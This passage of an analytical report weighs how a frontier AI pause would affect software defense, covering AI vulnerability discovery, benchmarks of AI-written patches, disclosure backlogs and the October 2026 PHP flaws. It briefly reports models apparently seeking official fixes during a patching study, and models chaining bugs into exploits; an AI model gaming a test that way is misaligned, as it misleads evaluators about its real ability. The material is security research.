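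Finding logic flaws seems to depend more on the model than finding memory errors does, because most logic flaws cause no crash. A harness can test a cheap model's guesses about memory errors and discard the wrong ones, but for logic flaws it has to rely much more on the model's judgment of what the program was supposed to do.

Stronger models probably help most with combining flaws. Cloudflare and the security company Palo Alto Networks, both Glasswing partners, reported that Mythos Preview had combined several minor bugs into a serious attack. In one of Anthropic's tests, it used four vulnerabilities together to escape a web browser's protections and take control of the computer. An older model might have found all four bugs, but if it hadn't shown how they combined, a maintainer would have seen four minor reports and had little reason to fix them quickly.

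The clearest recent difference between model generations is in breaking into whole networks. AISI's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, has stronger defenses than earlier ones and no deliberately planted route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two models broke in on every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A pause that began before GPT-6 Astra would have kept this ability from attackers and from defenders testing their own networks. However, breaking into a network is a different task from finding a new flaw in source code, and it may depend more on planning over many steps.

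### Which inputs a pause would freeze

Engineers could keep improving harnesses throughout a pause. Provos improved his after watching it fail once, and in DARPA's contest a system's reliability mattered more than which model it used. The usual proposals for a pause would not stop this work, and some engineers might have more time for it because they would not have to adapt their tools to each new model.

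Companies could also spend more on running the models they have. In AISI's tests, according to IAPS, raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 percent. For comparison, replacing Opus 4.6 with an early version of Mythos Preview at the same token limit raised the average from 16 to 22 steps of a 32-step attack, a 38 percent increase. These tests involved attacks on simulated networks, so the gains might be different when models search for flaws in code.

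Models also get cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost AISI an estimated 28 cents per task, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5, released about five months earlier. A pause limited to the frontier would let developers keep making cheaper models that match older ones.

But spending more can't fully make up for a weaker model, which may misunderstand a program and repeat the same mistake in a thousand searches. AISI found that newer models gain more from a higher token limit, so freezing the model also limits what extra spending can achieve.

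Whether a pause would stop models from improving depends on its terms. After pretraining produces a base model, developers improve it with further training, called post-training. Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, says it built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Mythos Preview also improved between two versions that AISI tested, and only the later one completed AISI's second cyber range. A pause that banned only new base models would leave room for gains like these, but a ban on any stronger model would not.

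### How far behind the open-weight models are

Companies can withhold their best closed models from defenders such as the volunteer who maintains the pump controller's library, but anyone can download an open-weight model. Defenders without special access therefore have to wait roughly as long as open-weight models take to match the best closed ones.

In October 2026, Lee and Barry of Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated this gap with an updated version of the index that Epoch AI had used for Mythos. They took the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, and looked for the closed models with similar scores. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the figures:

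| Model | Access | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | August 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | April 2026 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Closed | By October 2026 | 171 |

GLM-5.3 scores between the closed models of March and April, six to seven months before October. Some scores are based on only a few tests, and most of the tests measure exploiting flaws rather than finding them, so the gap in finding flaws could well be smaller.

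The starting date also matters. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, only about four or five months after the closed models it resembles. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also compares release dates. In July it estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The older GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks but nearly seven on long simulated attacks, where it kept getting stuck. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in its assessment of GLM-5.2, independently matched it to Opus 4.6, the same closed model it matched on AISI's short tasks.

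Anthropic's researchers also think the gap is short. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could in April. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting such models, but its conclusion roughly agrees with Epoch AI's scores. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that a Chinese model whose weights became public in November matched Anthropic's June model on three new cyber ranges.

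If these gaps persist, a pause at the frontier would not immediately affect defenders who rely on open-weight models, because for roughly the first half year they would mostly be gaining abilities that closed models had before the pause. It would immediately affect defenders who get each new frontier model early, such as the large companies in Glasswing. An international pause that also covered open-weight developers would hold back both groups.

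## Do AI-written fixes work?

By mid-2026, the best AI agents could nearly always write a patch that stopped the attack they had been shown, but on hard flaws only a little more than half of their patches were correct. A patch that needs hours of checking helps the volunteer who maintains the pump controller's library much less than one that is safe to accept.

### What a correct patch must do

*SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025) sets three conditions for a correct patch: it fixes the reported flaw, keeps the program's intended behavior, and adds no new flaw. Fixing the flaw means blocking every way to trigger it, including ways the bug report doesn't mention.

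Suppose that in a newer version of the library, two functions store a device's name, and both use the same helper to copy it into sixteen bytes of memory. A researcher reports that a device can crash the controller by greeting it with a 200-character name. An AI agent responds by adding one line:

```c
void save_name(struct device *d, const char *name)
{
    strcpy(d->name, name);           /* room for 16 bytes */
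}

void greet_device(struct device *d, const char *name)
{
    if (strlen(name) > 12) return;   /* the agent's patch */
    save_name(d, name);
}

void rename_device(struct device *d, const char *name)
{
    save_name(d, name);
}
```

The controller now ignores the 200-character greeting, so the test passes. But the copy in `save_name` is still unsafe, and an attacker's device can reach it by connecting under a short name and then renaming itself to a long one. The patch also rejects "north-pump-07", a legitimate thirteen-character name that worked before.

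A better patch would limit the copy inside `save_name`, which would protect both routes. But if the new code cuts every name to fifteen characters, a device called "north-pump-07-a2" is stored under the same name as "north-pump-07-a". If the controller uses names to decide which devices may stop a pump, the patch has created a new vulnerability.

### How to check a patch

The quickest check is to rebuild the program and rerun the input that triggered the flaw. This catches patches that don't work at all, but the agent's patch above would pass. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this check misses. It tested 11 AI agents on 213 flaws in C and C++ programs, chosen because their cause lay away from where the program crashed. On average, the agents stopped the original crash in 83 percent of the tasks but wrote a correct patch in only 45 percent. Their most common mistake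 was the one in the example, adding a check near the crash that leaves other routes to the flaw open.

Regression tests, the tests a project already has, check whether a patch has broken something that used to work, but they miss anything that nobody thought to test. In PHP, for example, `range(9.9, '0')` should count down from 9.9, even though the second value is text. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatically written patch that stopped a crash in this command by rejecting any mixture of numbers and text. The patch passed all of PHP's existing tests and failed only the new test that PHP's developers had added with their own fix.

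Yu and colleagues collected 209 cases in which developers had added such a test. Over 40 percent of the AI-written patches that passed the usual checks failed the developers' new tests. Researchers can use these tests to grade patches for old flaws, but a new flaw usually has no such test until somebody has worked out the right fix. Some of the tests also enforce a project's conventions, so a patch can fail for a minor reason.

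Another method is to run the program before and after the patch on many harmless inputs and compare the results. This would reveal that the controller no longer accepts "north-pump-07". Shen and colleagues examined 18 patches that failed only this check, and all 18 were wrong. However, they compared each patched program with one they had repaired correctly themselves. A maintainer facing a new flaw has only the faulty program for comparison, and a correct patch is sometimes meant to change the results.

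Fuzzing the patched program tests many variations of the original attack. In *PatchBench*, fuzzing that stayed close to the original attack typically found 33 more inputs that triggered the same flaw, while ordinary fuzzing found four. But a fuzzer that only sends greetings will never find the renaming route, and it won't detect a flaw that causes no crash. Even after all of these checks, about 7 percent of the patches that Shen and colleagues had accepted from OpenAI's agent Codex still left part of the cause in place.

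An AI agent can search more deliberately for other ways to exploit a patched flaw. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) had one agent repair a program and another attack the repaired version. In 41 of 101 runs, the attacker found a new way to exploit the same flaw after the patch had blocked the original attack.

A formal proof covers every possible input. Someone states a rule in mathematical form, such as "`save_name` never writes more than sixteen bytes", and a program called a constraint solver checks whether any input could break it. ExtractFix, an older repair tool, checks its patches this way, according to *SoK: Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025). The solver would find the renaming route. But it checks only the stated rule, so the patch that gives two devices the same name would still pass. It is also difficult to state the right rules for a large program.

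The remaining check is human review, which can draw on knowledge that no test or document contains. A maintainer may know, for example, that device names decide who can stop a pump. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), human experts clearly preferred one tool's patches to Codex's, although automatic checks showed no difference between them. But review takes a lot of time, and people make mistakes too. An earlier study found that about 12 percent of security patches were defective.

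Official fixes can stay incomplete for years. In 2016, the maintainers of plexus-utils, a Java library, added a check to stop archives from writing files outside a chosen folder. The check only tested whether each file's path began with the folder's path, so an archive meant for the folder `target` could still write to a neighboring folder called `target_EVIL`. The maintainers corrected this more than nine years later. Iranmanesh and colleagues found apparent gaps of this kind in the official fixes for 40 of their 101 vulnerabilities, so it would be unfair to expect AI-written patches to be perfect.

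### 1Password's FLAWED study

The best-known pessimistic result comes from 1Password, which sells a password manager. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious vulnerabilities. The acronym stands for "fix-like artifacts with embedded defects".

The six flaws were in Linux, Chrome, the mail server Exim, the messaging software ActiveMQ, Google's coding agent Gemini CLI, and Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications. Each official fix changed several files, functions or code paths. The flaws all became public between late March and mid-May 2026. Hoodlet told Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that the team wanted recent flaws so that the models could not have learned the fixes in training.

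The models worked in three ways. They wrote a patch in one go, revised it with the help of an automatic checker, or explored the code freely. The researchers also wrote nine prompts for each flaw, varying their style, completeness and accuracy. Some misstated the cause or suggested the wrong fix. With 20 attempts at each combination, the two models produced 6,480 patches.

A patch counted as a success if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing the program's behavior. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results, leaving out 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked for the official fix:

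| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw without unwanted changes | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behavior | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The success rate rose to 31 percent when the prompt contained only correct information and fell to 15 percent when the prompt was wrong about the cause or the fix.

Some patches blocked only some of the ways to reach a flaw, and others added a check that passed the tests but left the cause in place. In Spring AI, for example, attackers could send text that the program would run as a command. Both models often tried to neutralize certain characters. The correct fix was to replace the component that ran the commands with a restricted one that could not run anything harmful, whatever the text contained. More than a third of the patches that fixed a flaw were fragile in this way. A separate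 1Password page, *Closing the gap between assumption and reality*, puts the share of robust fixes at only 17 percent.

An attempt cost $2 to $3 on average. At a 26 percent success rate, a correct patch takes about four attempts, or roughly $10. Working out which of the four patches is correct costs more than generating them.

These results don't show how often AI-written patches fail in general, because the study tested thousands of patches for only six flaws, and success rates varied considerably between flaws. The researchers also chose flaws with complicated fixes, while many real repairs take a line or two. The 26 percent figure depends on how many misleading prompts they included, so the 31 percent figure is probably more relevant to a maintainer who has received an accurate report. 1Password now acknowledges criticism that its cost limits and default settings may have reduced the models'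 performance.

The two models also did most of the grading, and people reviewed the cases where the models disagreed. If both models misjudged a patch in the same way, probably nobody noticed. The study didn't test how often human engineers would have fixed these six flaws correctly on the first attempt.

1Password has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the findings, and one of its pages presents them next to product demonstrations. But it doesn't obviously profit from distrust of AI patches in particular, and it published all 6,480 patches so that others can check the grading.

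Press coverage made the result look somewhat better than it was. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* reported that 47 percent of the patches fixed a vulnerability without introducing new problems, but that figure seems to include patches that wrongly changed other behavior. CyberScoop also notes that the study left out newer models, such as Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some other tests have given low results. *cve bench* tested five models on 20 real vulnerabilities, and the best success rate was 50 percent overall and 60 percent under the most favorable test conditions. In *Why LLMs Fail* (2026), 24.8 percent of 319 patches that Gemini 3.0 Flash wrote for Java programs were fully correct. Another 10 percent passed the tests but left the programs open to attack.

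### CodeMender and other favorable evidence

Results are better on a more ordinary mix of flaws. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tested general coding agents on the 63 flaws planted for DARPA's contest, giving each agent the input that caused the crash and up to three attempts. The best agents correctly patched about 45 of the 63. The team reviewed all 630 results by hand and judged that about 80 percent of those agents' patches that passed the automatic checks were correct.

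These are large improvements on the tools that came before language models. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) cites a test in which the best of those tools produced a patch worth testing for about 20 percent of real vulnerabilities. Fewer than half of those patches worked, so the tools fixed roughly one vulnerability in eleven.

*Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind AI agent with careful checks built around it. The agent uses a debugger and a code browser to trace a flaw to its cause. In one case, the crash report showed a memory overflow, but the cause was a mistake in how another part of the program tracked nested XML elements.

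CodeMender then writes a patch and tests it with most of the methods described above, including fuzzing, constraint solvers, and comparisons of the program's behavior before and after the change. A second language model compares the old and new code and looks for anything the patch might have broken. If a check fails, the agent revises the patch. Google's researchers review every passing patch before sending it to a project.

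In its first six months, CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, some as large as 4.5 million lines. This shows that maintainers will accept AI-written patches for serious software. But Popa and Flynn don't say how many patches Google's reviewers or the projects' maintainers rejected, so we can't calculate a success rate. As a rough comparison, maintainers had accepted about 70 percent of the patches from OpenAI's Patch the Planet, which also relied on professional engineers.

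CodeMender can also protect code before anyone finds a particular flaw. Google used it to add annotations to parts of libwebp, a widely used image library, so that the compiler adds checks on memory use. Attackers once used an overflow in libwebp to break into iPhones without any action by the owner. Popa and Flynn say the annotations would have made that flaw impossible to exploit.

In July 2026, Google connected CodeMender to its fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz. When OSS-Fuzz finds a memory flaw in a C or C++ project, maintainers can now receive a proposed patch along with the report. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) says that the system sends nothing to projects that restrict AI-written code, and that Google's engineers review the proposed patches as a temporary measure. Volunteer maintainers might therefore get patches that someone else has already checked. But the review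 takes engineers' time, which limits how many patches Google can send.

### Do better models write better patches?

Two studies compared models from different generations within the same harness. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) used 112 real bugs and counted a patch as correct if it passed the tests the developers wrote for their own fix. Shen and colleagues applied their full set of checks to patches for the 213 hard flaws.

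| Study | Models, older to newer | Stopped the known attack | Correct patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7 | 77.7% to 90.2% | 43.8% to 60.7% |
| Shen and colleagues | GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% to 98.1% | 42.3% to 58.2% |
| Shen and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.8 | 85.9% to 93.0% | 38.0% to 47.9% |
| Shen and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.7% to 77.9% | 31.5% to 44.1% |

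In every pair, the newer model's share of correct fixes was 10 to 17 percentage points higher, and the two models were released roughly a year or less apart. Some of the improvement in the two Claude comparisons may come from the move from Anthropic's Sonnet models to its Opus models, which are larger and more expensive.

Newer models may also have seen more of the official fixes during training, which could inflate the gain that Le and colleagues measured. On an older public test, Shen and colleagues found that about a quarter of the agents' patches closely resembled the developers' own. For *PatchBench*, they moved each flaw into a newer version of its program and rewrote the surrounding code, which almost eliminated copied fixes. Newer models still did much better than older ones.

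A poor harness can cancel out the benefit of a better model. Buttercup, which came second in DARPA's contest, solved 42.7 percent of the *PatchBench* tasks using GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model solved 58.2 percent in a general-purpose harness, where the older GPT-5 did almost as well as Buttercup.

Engineers could make some progress on patches during a pause by improving the harness. In *P2Patch*, repeatedly attacking and repairing each program with the same small model raised the average share of hidden test attacks that the patches blocked from 78.1 to 84.7 percent, but also raised the cost per flaw from $0.45 to $2.09. Team Atlanta also got better results by collecting patches from three agents and having a model choose among them. Simply spending more helps less, since when Shen and colleagues raised the limit from $5 to $25 per flaw, the best agent's share of correct patches rose only from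 59.2 to 61.5 percent, and for 67 of the 213 flaws, none of the 11 agents produced a correct patch.

The models in the table are all older than GPT-6 Astra, so the best agents probably do better now. Suppose they get 60 out of 100 hard patches right, and a year of progress would raise that to between 70 and 77. If frontier AI paused for a year and harnesses didn't improve, the volunteer would get about four bad patches in every ten instead of two or three. That is a real loss, but the volunteer would have to check all ten in either case.

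A pause would cause a larger loss later, by postponing the time when maintainers can accept most patches after a brief look. If that requires 95 percent of hard patches to be correct, it is another two to three and a half years away at the recent pace. A one-year pause could delay it by up to a year, though engineers could make up some of that time by building better harnesses.

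## How long fixes take to reach the machines at risk

By early November 2026, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. As far as the company knew, maintainers had fixed 629 of them. A fix protects a machine only after the owner installs it, and there can be delays in confirming the flaw, fixing it, releasing the fix and installing the release.

### Where Anthropic's findings wait

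Anthropic (2026) tracks its open-source findings on a public dashboard, which gave these totals on November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models reported | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after a check | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without a check | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
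| Patched | 629 |

The longest queue is of possible flaws awaiting human review, before anyone contacts a maintainer. Six outside firms reproduce them, judge their severity and write the reports, but the firms had checked only about a sixth of the possible flaws. Roughly 28,000 had been neither checked nor reported. Anthropic calls this review "the rate limiting step".

The firms had also confirmed about 4,100 flaws that nobody had yet reported to maintainers. Some were already known or unlikely to be fixed, but Anthropic says many are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

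*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched as of May 22. Since then, Anthropic has reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers have patched about 100. Maintainers have now acknowledged 71 percent of the reports they received and patched 12 percent of the flaws. At their current pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the reports they already have. The actual time is probably shorter, because some reports are wrong and need no patch.

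### VulnCheck's lower count

The security firm VulnCheck counts far fewer fixes. Its researcher Patrick Garrity uses Anthropic's ledger, which lists individual findings, instead of the dashboard. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the ledger on November 2 with its state on September 8. The last row of this table adds the dashboard's count of patches, which Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, gave for September:

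| | September 8 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Made public in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 |

It would be fairer to compare the 217 fixes with the 5,087 flaws Anthropic has reported than with all 37,966 findings, because most of the findings are unconfirmed and unseen by maintainers. Garrity thinks 217 fixes for 37,966 findings looks like "a staggering failure".

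The ledger also seems to miss many fixes. VulnCheck has counted 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. A CVE doesn't prove that a fix exists, and one finding can have more than one CVE number, but the difference is large. Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally, in large batches. The ledger gained 15 fixes between September and November, while the dashboard gained 208, so VulnCheck's trend probably reflects record-keeping more than repairs.

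Garrity also takes the jump in duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the jump shows that the models often reported the same bug twice. The 18 published flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them are better evidence for Garrity's worry. If other researchers can find these flaws during the wait, attackers may be able to as well.

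Some of the delay is deliberate. Several maintainers in Project Glasswing asked for slower reporting, and Anthropic says it considers how many reports a maintainer already has. Sending all 28,000 unchecked findings at once would improve the dashboard's figures but wouldn't get anything fixed sooner.

### Handing the checking to maintainers

On October 8, Anthropic launched the Open Source Security Scanner, which lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. The company said it was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings" (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk.

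By November the dashboard showed only 3,225 unchecked reports. Anthropic explains that it stopped counting many of the findings it had reported because they were duplicates. Some maintainers had presumably already spent time on these duplicates.

Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer of the download tool curl, said on November 6 that he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. He gave the status of 34 of them. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, six were low-severity vulnerabilities, and nine still needed a decision. He had rejected about three-quarters of the 25 reports he had decided on.

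Anthropic's claim that 94.2 percent of its findings are real covers only findings that an outside firm has checked, and it counts bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainer doesn't plan to fix. VulnCheck uses the curl result to question that figure, but it links curl's reports to the scanner, which skips the outside check. Curl is also a hard test, because people had already searched it with several AI tools.

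Still, curl's experience suggests that the scanner would shift work from Anthropic's queue to that of the volunteer who maintains the pump controller's library. The volunteer also couldn't rely on the model's severity ratings to decide which reports to read first. In September, among findings rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent, according to Garrity.

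### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP, a programming language, runs more than 70 percent of websites by some estimates. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in 2024 somebody noticed a bug that had been in PHP for about 12 years, but it did not seem important at the time. In August 2026, as part of the Patch the Planet program, the research group Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that researchers working with AI turned the old bug into working exploits in two weeks.

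The security company Wiz independently found the same flaw and a second one, either of which could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. According to OpenAI, over about two months PHP's maintainers led the work on the fixes, while Wiz, Cloudflare and others helped prepare protections for websites. They planned to keep the details secret until October 21 at 14:00 UTC, when everyone would get the fixes at the same time.

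Krazit (2026) writes in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, "They almost pulled it off." The timeline below draws on posts that Mowshowitz collected and on Greig's (2026) *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*. It also draws on two security firms' records from decoy servers, which attract and log attacks: GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) and OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026).

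| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 12 | The PHP project reserves CVE numbers for the two flaws | GreyNoise |
| October 16 | A software supplier hears that a PHP announcement is coming and finds one of the flaws that night | Mowshowitz |
| October 17 | Amazon's decoy servers record an apparent attempt to use the flaws | Greig |
| October 20, 21:57 | The first request resembling an exploit reaches OffSeq's decoys | OffSeq |
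| October 21, before 08:00 | The secrecy breaks down, more than six hours early | Mowshowitz |
| October 21, 08:36 | A scanning tool named after the flaws reaches GreyNoise's decoys | GreyNoise |
| October 21, 14:00 | Planned release of the fixes | Mowshowitz |
| October 26 | The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists the flaws as exploited | GreyNoise |
| October 28, 05:14 | An attacker takes over one of GreyNoise's decoys, its first confirmed success | GreyNoise |

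Dan Lorenc, whose company made the discovery on October 16, said his team gave a frontier model the prompt "find bad vulnerabilities in PHP". Lorenc already knew there was something to find in PHP, which makes the discovery less impressive. But everyone else could learn the same from the advance notice that the PHP Foundation later gave website owners.

Lorenc also shipped fixed copies of PHP before the planned release, and later apologized to the maintainers for the extra stress. Shipping early protected Lorenc's customers but put everyone else at some risk, because attackers can learn about a flaw from its fix.

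Some websites shut down until they could update. The forum 4chan stopped accepting posts, and the Internet Archive, which stores old copies of web pages, briefly went offline. The Archive's staff used Claude to write fixes for their older versions of PHP, then tested the fixes with simulated attacks before bringing the site back.

The attacks before the fix may have done no damage. Amazon could not tell whether the attempt it recorded on October 17 would have worked on a real system, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026). On October 23, Greig reported that dozens of experts knew of no successful attack and that most published exploits worked only under ideal laboratory conditions. The security company Sophos had reported a successful attack but then withdrawn the claim.

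On October 28, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that China-linked hackers had used the flaws against targets in four countries. They had compromised 24 firewalls, the devices that filter a network's traffic, and broken into a network linked to the US government. By then, GreyNoise had recorded more than 209,000 attempts to exploit the flaws on its decoys, and two had succeeded. The first successful attempt came a week after the fix, so organizations that updated within a few days were probably safe from that attack.

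*AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a standard process that OpenAI has since proposed for such cases. Maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw and test a fix, partly by asking frontier models to find ways around it. They then give early notice to organizations that protect many others, such as hosting companies, and bring in governments. More companies learn of the flaw shortly before the fix is released, and the responders keep helping afterward. Each additional company told early can prepare its defenses, but can also leak the flaw. OpenAI is asking maintainers and others how to balance preparation against the risk of leaks.

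Keeping flaws secret until they are fixed may also protect users less than it used to. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn small public clues into working exploits. He wants projects to patch and release faster. A pause would not restore the lost protection, because models that can find flaws like those in PHP are already in use, but it might stop the problem from getting worse.

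### Fixes that never reach a release

A maintainer can fix a flaw and still leave users of older versions exposed. Programmers normally change a project's development copy first, and somebody then has to copy the fix into the older versions people still use, a step called backporting. Roi Nisimi of Orca Security searches for projects that have skipped this step. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), he says the results are "in the thousands".

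Suppose the volunteer fixes the name-copying mistake in the development copy of the pump controller's library but forgets to fix it in the latest release. The pump company uses that release in its next update, which therefore still contains the mistake. The development copy is public, so attackers can read the volunteer's note explaining the mistake.

Nisimi found that most of these maintainers knew they were fixing a security flaw and often cited its advisory number. He blames missing or broken automation, particularly in small projects whose few maintainers focus on new features. Only the maintainers know which old versions they still support, so an outsider can't simply do the work for them.

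The PHP flaws affected versions 5.4 to 8.5, but only versions 8.2 and later got ready-made updates, according to OffSeq. For versions 7.4 to 8.1, users had to build corrected source code themselves, and OffSeq lists no fix for older versions. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) points out that many servers run outdated versions.

### How long installation takes

The credit-rating company Moody's found that organizations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are already exploiting, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October. Organizations probably take longer to patch other flaws, since they have less reason to hurry. An organization that took three months to install the PHP fixes would finish in late January 2027, twelve weeks after the first successful attack on GreyNoise's decoys.

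A single figure cannot show whether patching has become faster. But if attackers have sped up as much as Rob Joyce says, organizations would have to install fixes much faster than before to avoid being exposed for longer.

Money helps to some extent. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws that Mythos had found. A water company cannot do that, and even the bank, with plenty of money, needed many more people to deal with the fixes.

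Patching in a hurry risks breaking things. Within about a week in mid-November, Apple, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the US National Security Agency and the US Federal Aviation Administration all had outages. Hendrix and Faler, citing the Wall Street Journal, say this suggests that the rush to patch is causing failures. The timing could also be partly a coincidence. But if hurried patches did cause the outages, other companies have good reason to test patches for longer, and their machines will stay exposed while they do.

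Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux project, sees signs that the surge in AI-prompted patches has peaked. But OpenAI expects significant finds like those in PHP to "increase sharply in the coming months", according to Zorz.

### Equipment that nobody updates

Some machines will never get the fix. Ellis (2026), in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, describes an airport computer that still runs Windows XP, released in 2001, because nobody has updated other software on it, and that software depends on something older than the iPhone. Ellis also mentions routers that nobody remembers buying and systems whose supplier went out of business in 2011.

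Ellis argues that most work on AI for defense focuses on problems that code changes can fix, while state-backed hackers hide in this forgotten equipment. He gives no count of such machines, so their share of the total risk is unclear. But his argument implies a limit to what a better supply of patches can achieve. If the company that made the pump controller has closed, nobody may be able to build an update for it, even if the volunteer fixes the library within an hour. The water company would then have to replace the controller or disconnect it from the internet.

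### Which delays a stronger model could shorten

Suppose a report waits 60 days for the volunteer's attention, and the patch then takes two days to write. The pump company needs 30 days to build and test its own update, and the water company installs it 90 days later. The whole process takes 182 days. A model that writes the patch instantly saves two days. If its reports are also reliable enough for the volunteer to deal with each one within ten days, that saves another 50. Of the 130 days left, 120 depend on the two companies.

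A stronger model could therefore save the most time before a release by confirming flaws. If its reports were as reliable as those that Anthropic's outside firms have checked, most of the 28,000 waiting findings would need much less human review. Better severity ratings would also let maintainers start with the dangerous flaws. A pause would postpone these gains, though better harnesses might deliver some of them.

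Writing patches is already fast. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a single run in which a model confirmed 948 flaws in Linux that let an ordinary user gain greater control of a machine, and wrote a patch for each. The run, including the search, cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. People still had to check the proposed patches, and AI-written patches often fail such checks. A model that made fewer mistakes would shorten the review, but one that only wrote patches faster would not.

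Existing models can do much of the work of backporting fixes, as the Internet Archive's staff showed. Small projects lack someone to decide which versions to support, test each one and publish it. A stronger model might need less supervision, but paying a maintainer for a few days a month would probably help sooner.

The delays after a release have more to do with how organizations work. Ellis lists change approvals, compliance reviews, purchasing rules, and the need to get many people to agree. These steps exist because a bad patch can stop a company's payroll or disrupt a hospital, while an attacker whose exploit fails can try again. A more capable model could test an update on a copy of the system and find problems before they cause an outage. It could also do some of the work of Bank of America's contractors. This would save significant time only where managers trust the results enough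 to drop some of the old steps. The water company would still have to stop the pump.

Contracts and laws can also delay fixes. A water company may have to wait for the manufacturer's update if changing a controller's software on its own would end its support contract. OpenAI has asked whether governments or operators that have lost administrative access to systems they own or are authorized to manage should use a vulnerability to get in and patch them. Ellis raises the harder case of patching machines in wartime without their owners' cooperation. An AI agent that can break into an unpatched server could probably also repair it, but someone would have to give it permission and accept responsibility if the server stopped working.

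## Can AI move old code into memory-safe languages?

Translating the pump controller's library from C to Rust would remove nearly all of its memory errors, known or not, whereas a patch removes one flaw. Nobody would have to confirm, rate and report each error, so translation avoids most of the queues that delay ordinary repairs. The water company would still have to install the new version, but one update would remove hundreds of possible flaws.

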